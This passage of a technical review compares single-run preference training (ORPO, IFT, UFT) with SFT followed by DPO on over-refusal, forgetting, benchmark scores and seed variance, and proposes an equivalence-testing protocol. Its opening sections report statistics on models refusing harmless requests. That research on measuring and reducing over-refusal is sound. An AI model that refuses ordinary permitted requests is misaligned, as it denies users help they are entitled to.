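In the Hausa study, adding 7,000 machine-translated examples cut over-refusal after SFT from 40.5% to 24.5%, but over-refusal after DPO stayed at 11%. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the lack of change after DPO to the extra pairs, in which both answers were safe and differed only in quality, so DPO learned little from them about when to refuse.

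The type of harmless example matters too. *How I Aligned Your Model* adds short, direct tasks to its safety data because otherwise nearly all the short task requests in that data would be paired with refusals. A model could then learn to refuse requests because they are short and direct.

In these experiments, changing the data within one stage changed over-refusal by 10 to 26 points. Adding DPO changed it by less than 10 points for the four Arabic-capable models in the table and by almost 30 in the Hausa test. One of the Llama runs with the alternative pairs ended with over-refusal at 74.8%. A 10-point difference between a single run and a sequential recipe would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of the number of stages unless both used the same data.

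### What carries over to a single run

ORPO has an advantage over DPO on a model that rarely refuses because its SFT term directly raises the probability of a refusal, starting with the first word, as the successful SFT stage did for Manacá-1B. ORPO can also learn from pairs that rank a helpful answer above a needless refusal, like those in the Arabic experiments, whereas IFT could only imitate the helpful answer. Neither of these uses of ORPO requires two stages, but both require the right examples in the dataset.

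A single run may also protect refusals better, since the model would keep seeing them while it learned from ordinary preference pairs. In the OLMo experiment, the model saw refusals during SFT, and later training on 60,000 preference pairs about other things apparently eroded them. None of these studies tested whether mixing refusals with ordinary preference pairs prevents this. Any protection would end with the run, and the arithmetic experiment suggests that any later fine-tuning could erode refusals.

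These arguments don't establish that a single run is as safe as a sequential recipe. That would require comparing single-run ORPO or IFT with SFT followed by DPO, using the same base model and safety data, and Nguyen and colleagues left out DPO. The Arabic and Hausa studies started from finished assistants, which already refused at least 70% of harmful prompts. A base model may refuse as few as 16%, so a single run has more to teach, and DPO's effects on a finished assistant are a poor guide to how well a single run would teach it.

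The argument about IFT is based entirely on its similarity to SFT. If that similarity holds, a developer would have to find the right proportion of refusals for each base model by trial and error.

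## Knowledge, reasoning and diversity after one run or two

When DPO removes refusals that SFT taught, the model is forgetting, which means that later training erases some of the effect of earlier training. Forgetting is the best argument for a single run, because a model that learns both objectives together has no separate SFT stage to forget. Training in either one run or two can still damage the knowledge and reasoning that the base model acquired in pre-training.

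### How a second stage can undo the first

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, measure how far a model falls short of the best compromise between the two losses. With a weight $w$ on DPO, the shortfall is

$$G_w(\theta) = \big[w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)\big]-\min_{\theta'}\big[w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta')+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\big].$$

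They prove that for some datasets, sequential training never closes this gap, however long the two stages last. The proof assumes that an answer's score is a linear function of the weights, which is exactly true of a language model only if training changes only the last layer. It also assumes that both stages have the same number of steps and that DPO comes before SFT, the reverse of the usual order.

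The proof needs only a model with one adjustable number $\theta$ and one training example per loss, chosen so that SFT pushes $\theta$ up and DPO pushes it down. The example works in the usual order too. Suppose SFT raises $\theta$ from 0 to 6, and the result becomes the reference model for DPO. With $\beta = 1$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1+e^{(\theta-6)/2}\big).$$

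The two losses are mirror images, so a DPO stage as long as the SFT stage returns $\theta$ to 0. The SFT loss is then back at its starting value of 0.69 and the DPO loss is 0.05, for an average of 0.37. At $\theta = 3$, both losses would be 0.20.

However, DPO passes through $\theta = 3$ on the way down, after less than a quarter of its steps. Stopping there would give the best even compromise, so the problem in this example is that the second stage lasts too long. A model with more weights may never pass through the best compromise, as happens in the paper's two-parameter illustration.

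The theorem also shows only that such datasets exist. Fernando and colleagues checked their real data for conflicts and found signs of inconsistent answers to similar prompts, but nothing as clear as the constructed example.

### Joint training on Llama 3

The obvious joint method, Mix, adds the DPO and SFT losses at every step. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT need less compute because they update on only one loss at a time. ALRIGHT picks DPO with probability $w$ and SFT otherwise, and under the same assumptions its gap shrinks towards zero as training gets longer. MAXRIGHT multiplies each loss's distance from its own minimum by that loss's weight, then trains on the loss with the larger result. Unlike ORPO, all three methods can use separate datasets for the two objectives.

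The main test used Llama 3 8B, with 24,000 GPT-4-written answers for SFT and 6,000 HH-RLHF pairs for DPO. The sequential models went through SFT first. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to HH-RLHF prompts with the chosen answers in that dataset. The table gives percentages for three balances between the objectives. The sequential models set the balance by spending three, two or one of their four epochs on SFT.

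| Training | MMLU: mostly SFT | MMLU: even | MMLU: mostly DPO | Win rate: mostly SFT | Win rate: even | Win rate: mostly DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Mix | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

The results show little sign of lost knowledge. The sequential model's MMLU score fell by only half a point as DPO took up more of the training. Fernando and colleagues say their methods consistently beat the baselines on MMLU, but ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT each score below the sequential model in one of the three settings.

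The win rates, by contrast, favor joint training by 19 to 31 points. The sample answers suggest why. Asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model replied, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The joint models gave proper lists of fishing gear. DPO on HH-RLHF, whose dialogues are short and chatty, had apparently overwritten the fuller style of the GPT-4 examples. This is real forgetting, but probably much of it comes from training on good example answers first and much weaker preference data afterward. A judge that favors detail would also exaggerate the difference, and the paper doesn't mention a correction for length.

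The stopping rule also favoured joint training. Joint runs could stop once they reached a target balance between the losses, while sequential runs always continued to the end. This is a serious flaw in the comparison, because the constructed example shows how much harm an overlong second stage can do.

Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama 3 8B, with up to 7% higher GPU utilisation. On Pythia-1B it took up to 53% longer, with up to 37% higher utilisation. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added very little overhead and sometimes took less time than sequential training. These methods may reduce forgetting, but DPO still needed a reference model from a separate SFT run, and MAXRIGHT needed one more run per loss to estimate the minima.

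It is unknown whether the result carries over to large models. The theorem doesn't depend on model size, but a model with more parameters has more room to satisfy both objectives. The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and training changed only small LoRA adapters in some of its attention layers.

### UFT on Mistral and Qwen

Wang and colleagues tested UFT, which treats example answers as answers with a perfect score, on Mistral-7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The single run mixed 20,000 UltraChat examples with 20,000 scored answers from HelpSteer2. The sequential models used SFT on the UltraChat examples, then DPO, KTO or UNA (the method that UFT extends) on HelpSteer2. The table leaves out KTO. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, and length is the average number of characters per AlpacaEval answer.

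| Model | Training | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench | LC | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 23.2 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 62.5 | 3.15 | 0.3 | 6,554 |
| | SFT | 29.5 | 51.1 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 6.33 | 8.1 | 908 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 26.6 | 47.8 | 42.2 | 62.4 | 4.81 | 1.1 | 5,654 |
| | SFT, then UNA | 26.8 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 5.24 | 1.3 | 4,945 |
| | UFT | 46.0 | 54.1 | 41.6 | 62.3 | 6.78 | 8.3 | 1,317 |
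| Qwen 32B | None | 43.0 | 57.8 | 85.8 | 83.2 | 7.97 | 8.5 | 2,176 |
| | SFT | 47.5 | 58.8 | 87.4 | 83.4 | 7.85 | 8.3 | 2,800 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 47.5 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 83.3 | 8.64 | 9.8 | 2,664 |
| | SFT, then UNA | 57.3 | 62.7 | 92.1 | 83.4 | 8.57 | 13.8 | 1,328 |
| | UFT | 64.1 | 66.7 | 90.7 | 83.4 | 8.67 | 13.8 | 1,307 |

On Mistral, the second stage seems to have badly damaged the model. After DPO, its answers were six times as long as after SFT and almost as long as the base model's, probably because it no longer ended them properly. This is a kind of forgetting, but DPO doesn't normally cause it. When Hua and colleagues added DPO to an SFT version of the same base model, its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score more than doubled. The damage seems more likely to come from a fault in the training or generation set-up than to be an unavoidable result of using two stages.

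UFT's lead also comes mostly from one test. The newer version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, averages six tests. Mistral averaged 32.8 with UFT and 29.1 with SFT followed by DPO, and IFEval accounted for 3.2 of the 3.7 points between them. MMLU scores varied by about half a point across all the Mistral models.

The Qwen results are better evidence. UFT and SFT followed by UNA treat the scored answers the same way, so the main difference is whether the model sees the two datasets together. They tied on AlpacaEval and nearly tied on MT-Bench. UFT led by 6.7 points on IFEval and 4 on TruthfulQA, and trailed by 1.4 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Here the sequential models mostly scored higher than SFT alone, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the degradation shrinks as models grow. Preventing forgetting can't fully explain UFT's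 lead on IFEval, because the second stage of sequential training raised the score from 47.5 to 57.3.

A high learning rate can lower benchmark scores more than an extra training stage does. In a preliminary search, SFT alone raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 38.0 to 44.5 at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, but cut it to 13.4 at $3\times10^{-4}$. The higher rate also lowered MMLU by almost seven points. Training in a single run has trade-offs too. Increasing the UltraChat examples from 16,000 to 260,000, with the scored data unchanged, lowered UFT's TruthfulQA score from 56.7 to 50.2.

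### IFT on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hua and colleagues used five tests from the older leaderboard, including ARC, which consists of school science questions, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. IFT, which learns from example answers alone, averaged 59.61 in one run starting from Mistral-7B, compared with 57.52 for SFT followed by DPO.

| Training | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | Average |
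|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.07 | 59.14 | 45.29 | 77.58 | 38.89 | 54.79 |
| SFT on UltraFeedback and UltraChat | 56.49 | 60.44 | 55.57 | 77.90 | 42.84 | 58.65 |
| IFT on the same data | 56.74 | 60.49 | 57.65 | 78.45 | 44.73 | 59.61 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 57.68 | 58.25 | 45.78 | 77.19 | 40.94 | 55.97 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 63.91 | 59.75 | 46.39 | 76.06 | 41.47 | 57.52 |

The sequential model started from an SFT model that averaged 55.97, and DPO raised that average by 1.55 points, with gains on every test except WinoGrande. Hua and colleagues note that the sequential models do worse than SFT alone, and they attribute this to a conflict between the objectives. But the higher-scoring SFT model, which averaged 58.65, had different training data.

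Changing the SFT data, without adding a stage, made a difference of 2.7 points, which is more than IFT's 2.1-point lead over the sequential recipe. That lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA, where changing the SFT data alone changed the score by almost ten points. On the other four tests, the sequential recipe averages 60.3 and IFT averages 60.1.

The cleanest comparison is between IFT and SFT, which used identical data. IFT scored one point higher, with most of the gain on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. DPO's large lead on ARC may also be weak evidence of greater knowledge, because ARC is a multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of complete answers, which DPO trains directly. When the models had to write out their answers instead, IFT scored 74.15 and the sequential model 73.98.

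### ORPO's answers to the same prompt

Average test scores say nothing about whether a model can still give more than one good answer. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts and used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured the average similarity between answers, where 1 means the same direction in that space:

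| Base model | Training | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | SFT, then DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2 | ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2 7B | SFT, then DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama-2 7B | ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

ORPO models give more similar answers to the same prompt than DPO models do, but less similar answers to different prompts. Someone who asks an ORPO model for career ideas and then regenerates the answer should expect much the same list, which is a drawback for brainstorming but not for factual questions. However, the answer should be more specific to the request, with less boilerplate. The narrow range of answers to the same prompt could also hinder later reinforcement learning, since methods like GRPO learn from differences between those answers.

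The same-prompt difference on Llama-2 is tiny, though, and the DPO models are the same two weak baselines that Hong and colleagues used on AlpacaEval. A weak model can easily give muddled answers that vary on the same prompt and evasive answers that sound alike across prompts, so a comparison with a well-tuned DPO model might look quite different.

### Repairing the sequential recipe

Developers who want to keep two stages can try to limit forgetting, most simply by using a lower learning rate or a shorter second stage. They can also limit how much the first stage changes the model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a version of SFT that does this. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it lowered the alignment tax (the loss of ability on tasks outside the alignment data), and a prolonged version left more room for improvement by DPO.

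Another remedy is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested this on Qwen3.5-4B with questions about company filings. SFT had taught the model several formats, including tool calls in a data format called JSON and one-word labels for routing a query. DPO then favoured long analytical answers over shorter ones without the figures and dates. Over eight runs, the average changes in accuracy after DPO were:

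| Task | Change in points | Preference pairs for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a filing | −0.55 | None |
| Writing a tool call | −3.52 | Yes |
| Choosing a routing label | −30 | None |

Forgetting thus persisted despite the SFT term, but mainly in routing. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is so unlike the long answers that DPO rewarded. The experiment had no run without the SFT term, so it may have prevented much larger losses or done nothing. Training also used a small set of artificial preferences and changed only 0.034% of the model's weights.

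The same study shows that a change in answer format can be mistaken for forgetting. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to have fallen to 62%, but it was 99% once the scoring program accepted "1" as well as "Item 1".

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 also point to partial losses. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) counted questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly afterwards. This count shows losses that gains elsewhere could hide in an average. SFT or reinforcement learning on base models caused low to moderate forgetting overall, alongside moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. Merging models, another proposed remedy, did not reliably help. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models with several DPO stages in a row and found that earlier preferences ranged from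 partly lost to improved, depending on how the objectives were related, the order in which they were trained and the strength of the training signal.

Yuan's SFT term repeats the chosen answers from the preference pairs, so the model never sees another routing label. Mixing the original SFT examples into the DPO stage would address that. ALRIGHT already does this if it starts from an SFT model instead of a base model, which makes it a sequential recipe that repeats some of the first stage. Mixing in these examples may weaken preference training, since ORPO did much better on Llama 3.1 after SFT once Gorbatovski and colleagues removed its SFT term. But that term repeated answers the model had just learned, and old examples of a different skill might interfere less.

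## Seeds, model size and tests of equivalence

Two recipes can get similar scores because they work equally well or because the test was too small to separate them. An ordinary significance test doesn't distinguish these cases. It measures how surprising the scores would be if the recipes were equally good, and a small test rarely produces scores surprising enough to be significant. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature is to conclude from a p-value above 0.05 that there is no difference.

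For example, in the Llama 3.1 8B experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, single-run ORPO (14.8%) trailed SFT followed by DPO (23.4%) by 8.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. If the test used a random 40 of the 805 prompts, the standard errors would be about 4.5 times as large. The same gap would then have a p-value of about 0.08, so a researcher could truthfully report "no significant difference" between two models that perform very differently.

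### Testing for a match

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose an equivalence margin $m$, the largest difference they will treat as a match. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large and check whether the data rule this out, once in each direction. For an observed difference $d$ with standard error $\text{SE}$, the two one-sided tests use

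$$z_L = \frac{d+m}{\text{SE}}, \qquad z_U = \frac{d-m}{\text{SE}}.$$

The recipes match at the 5% level if $z_L$ is above 1.645 and $z_U$ is below −1.645. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, $d \pm 1.645\,\text{SE}$, must lie entirely between $-m$ and $m$.

In the same study, training with ORPO's preference term after an SFT stage scored 24.1 (standard error 0.84), and DPO scored 23.4 (0.85). If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.7 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.84^2+0.85^2} = 1.20$, and the 90% interval runs from −1.3 to 2.7. This is enough to show that the two methods match within 3 points, but not within 2.

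That interval extends past 2 points only in ORPO's favor. Anyone who wants to replace two training runs with one mainly needs to know that the single run isn't much worse, which calls for a non-inferiority test. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* describes a similar case, in which surgeons expect a simpler operation to work about as well as the standard one. A non-inferiority test depends only on the lower end of the interval, and ORPO after SFT passes it even with a 2-point margin.

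The same arithmetic applies to the main claims about single runs:

| Comparison on AlpacaEval 2 | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO's preference term after SFT, minus SFT then DPO | +0.7 | −1.3 to 2.7 |
| ORPO in one run, minus SFT then DPO | −8.6 | −10.4 to −6.8 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α, minus Zephyr-β (raw win rates) | +0.3 | −1.9 to 2.6 |
| IFT in one run, minus SFT then DPO | −0.5 | −2.1 to 1.2 |

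Hua and colleagues published no standard errors for IFT, so the last row borrows 0.71, the value for single-run ORPO on Llama, for both models. The last two rows pass a 3-point test, but in both cases the recipes used different training data. In the one row that compares a single run with the sequential recipe on equal data, the single run is clearly worse. (Its 95% interval puts ORPO between 6.4 and 10.8 points behind.)

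A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares language models on English and Korean versions of logic puzzles, with a margin of 10 points. Four of the 12 models tested for equivalence did significantly better in one language, but they counted as equivalent because the difference was no more than 4.8 points. Even with that generous margin, single-run ORPO wouldn't count as equivalent to DPO on Llama, because the interval extends to −10.4.

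The choice of margin therefore matters. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers without a better basis use the smallest effect their study has the resources to detect. This is a poor fallback for training recipes, since the smallest studies would get the widest margins. It makes more sense to base the margin on how much the second stage adds. On Llama, DPO added 16.7 points to the score of SFT alone, so with a 3-point margin, a single-process run could lose 18% of that gain and still count as equivalent.

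Researchers also have to state the equivalence margin before they see the scores, because otherwise they can pick one that fits. Few seem to do so in the neighbouring field of model compression. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

### Shared prompts and repeated runs

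The intervals above treat the two models' errors as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. An easy prompt probably helps both, and that shared luck cancels in the difference. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2.$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' scores were above about 0.56, ORPO after SFT would also match DPO within 2 points. Calculating $\rho$ requires both models' scores on each prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that pairing reduces the noise from the choice of questions. Pairing doesn't remove the noise from randomly sampling a model's answers, but averaging several answers to each prompt can reduce it.

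The intervals are also too narrow because they omit variation between training runs. They describe one trained model per recipe, but a second run with a different random seed would give a different model, because the seed sets the order of the training examples and any random starting weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and the usual error bar for their 1,000 test questions was only ±3.4.

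Preference training can be much steadier. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three DPO seeds. In *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2%, while two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. On one group of 200 questions, the KTO runs differed by 6.5 points. There seems to be no standard figure for seed noise that one could apply to AlpacaEval.

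If a recipe's score varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and researchers train $k$ models per recipe, the total error is roughly

$$\text{SE}^2 = \text{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Gorbatovski and colleagues don't appear to have repeated their runs, so $k = 1$. A $\sigma$ of just over half a point would then push the interval for ORPO after SFT beyond 3 points, and the results would no longer establish a match. The evidence for single-run ORPO's 8.6-point deficit is much sturdier, because the deficit would remain significant until $\sigma$ reached about 3 points.

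### Twenty versions of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026), a single-author preprint, is the largest study with repeated seeds. It introduces OXRL, a framework that keeps the training code fixed and changes only the algorithm. The study covers about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one part, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each, and scored the results on GSM8K.

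ORPO scored highest, at 53.89% against 49.76% for DPO (p = 0.013). After correcting for multiple comparisons, Li counts ORPO among the methods that did not significantly beat DPO. If all 19 alternatives were as good as DPO, 19 independent tests at the 0.05 level would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it scored 11.5 points lower.

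This correction is right for someone who tries 19 methods and then picks the winner, but someone who planned from the start to test only ORPO could have used a threshold of 0.05. The results don't show a match in either case. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points in ORPO's favour, so the finding that "none of 20 DPO variants" beat DPO is just a stricter form of "no significant difference".

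Li also overestimates the statistical power of five seeds, giving them an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27, that would take about 80 seeds per method, even without the correction.

*PORT* (2024) reports the opposite order on the same test, with DPO at 58.91% and ORPO at 55.42%, after extensive tuning of each method, whereas Li used each variant's published default settings. The test has 1,319 questions, so the gap in *PORT* could be due to chance, and I wouldn't put much weight on either ranking.

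OXRL's runs with different seeds originally processed the training examples in the same order and produced identical models. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets that order and uses seed 0 unless the programmer passes another, which OXRL didn't do. As a result, DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% three times. After fixing the bug, Li got 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%.

Li reran five methods at 1.5B and some at 3B, but reran nothing at 7B and did not rerun ORPO. In the comparison of 20 variants, 12 had identical final losses across all five seeds, yet the table lists a spread in accuracy for every variant. The paper doesn't explain where that spread came from, and ORPO's p-value depends on it.

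OXRL also doesn't test single-process training, because Li started from Qwen models that had already been trained as assistants. Li then trained them on school mathematics problems and tested them on others. ORPO's first place shows at most that its loss works well as an extra training stage for one small model.

### Rankings at 3B and 7B

The study's warning about model size is more useful. The table shows GSM8K accuracy as a percentage. Strict scoring requires the answer in a set format, while lenient scoring looks for the number anywhere in the response.

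| Training | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With strict scoring, the ranking of the methods at 3B is exactly reversed at 7B. Li used LoRA at 7B, but LoRA and full training gave similar scores at 3B, so model size is the more likely cause.

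But much of the reversal reflects format. With lenient scoring, SimPO drops from first to third of these four at 7B. At 3B, the untrained model scored 10.7% strictly and 62.9% leniently, so the strict scores are a poor measure of its arithmetic. The comparison omits ORPO at both sizes. Gorbatovski and colleagues found small differences between losses at 3B and clear ones at 8B, which is better evidence that instruction-following results from small models are a poor guide to those from larger ones.

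Li's other tests show that any two recipes can match on a benchmark that training barely affects. On three general tests, the trained 1.5B models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, and the untrained model averaged 59.3%. Every recipe would pass an equivalence test there, and so would the untrained model. A match is therefore informative only on a test where the sequential recipe clearly beats SFT alone.

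### Equal epochs and equal compute

Training length is hard to equalise even when every recipe uses the same base model, prompts and answers. If a forward pass over one answer takes 1 unit of compute and a backward pass takes 2, SFT uses 3 units per prompt, ORPO 6 and DPO 8.

| Rule | SFT, then DPO | ORPO in one run |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch per stage | 11 units | 6 units |
| Two epochs in total | 11 units | 12 units |
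| Equal compute | 11 units | 11 units (1.8 epochs) |

In a hypothetical comparison, the sequential recipe scores 17, while ORPO scores 15 after one epoch and 18 after 1.8 epochs. The sequential recipe leads by 2 points if each stage runs for one epoch, but ORPO leads by 1 if both methods use equal compute. Both reports would be accurate, so researchers should say which rule they used and preferably report both results.

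Measured GPU-hours are a better basis for comparing compute than the number of passes, which is only a rough measure. By the count above, DPO should take 2.7 times as long as SFT, but in Li's timings DPO took 20 minutes and SFT took 14 with a 1.5B model, and DPO took about 360 minutes and SFT 330 with a 7B model.

The compute budget should include the search for good settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 24 settings for the single run, for a total of 216 units per prompt. They tried three learning rates for ORPO's preference term after SFT, for a total of 21 units, including the SFT stage. The single run had about ten times the search compute and still scored 9 points lower, so too little tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, although the best settings may have been outside the range they searched.

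### Choosing settings on the test

Picking the best of many runs by their benchmark scores favors lucky runs, so the the winner's score tends to be too high. If 24 settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 0.71 points, the best would look about 1.4 points better than it was. With three settings, the bias would be 0.6 points. Real settings share the same test prompts, so their errors are correlated and the bias is probably smaller.

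In their search over $\beta$, Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the learning rate for each value by its AlpacaEval 2 score and then reported that same score, which biases the results upward. This bias doesn't explain single-run ORPO's lower score, since its larger search should have raised that score. But a bias of half a point or more matters when claiming that two methods match within 2 or 3 points. Choosing settings on separate prompts and running the final benchmark once, with new seeds, would avoid it.

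### A protocol that could settle the question

| Part | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Starting models | Two families of base models, at about 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters |
| Recipes | SFT alone; SFT then DPO; ORPO in one run; IFT in one run |
| Data | The same prompts and chosen answers for all, including refusals and helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous; rejected answers for DPO and ORPO only |
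| Tuning | The same GPU-hours for each recipe at each size, using separate prompts |
| Final runs | At least five new seeds per recipe, after checking that different seeds give different models |
| Instruction-following | Length-controlled win rate on about 2,500 new prompts, and IFEval |
| Harmlessness | Attack success rate and over-refusal, on about 1,200 prompts each |
| Margin | No more than 3 points worse than SFT then DPO on any of the four measures |

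Because a single run has to pass on all four measures, the researchers need no Bonferroni correction for those measures. They do need one if they test several single-run methods or sizes and claim success when any of them passes. Requiring four passes also makes a good method more likely to fail by chance. If the tests were independent and a method equal to the sequential recipe had an 80% chance of passing each one, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. The table therefore uses sample sizes that give such a method a 95% chance of passing on each measure.

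For harmlessness, the number of prompts follows from a formula that Singh uses for compressed models:

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $p_d$ is the share of prompts on which the two models get different verdicts. With 10% disagreement, a 3-point margin and $z_\alpha = z_\beta = 1.645$, this gives about 1,200 prompts. XSTest's 250 safe prompts would support a margin of only about 6.6 points. (Singh applies the formula to two-sided equivalence and claims 80% power. By Lakens's formula the power is only 60%, because either of the two tests can fail. For the one-sided question here, the formula is correct.)

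Five seeds are enough for the win rate if its standard deviation between runs is at most about 1.2 points and the two models' errors across prompts have a correlation of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the researchers would need about 14 seeds. They could estimate the standard deviation from the first five runs of SFT followed by DPO, then fix the number of seeds before comparing any recipes.

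The final runs are feasible at 8 billion parameters. Twenty runs would take about 20 to 40 GPU-days, plus the extra SFT stage, if each took the three to six hours on eight GPUs that Gorbatovski and colleagues needed per configuration. Tuning would take more compute than the final runs, and the 30-billion-parameter models would take still more. A group with a small budget could therefore start with one model family at 8B and publish the verdict on every prompt so that others can add to the data.
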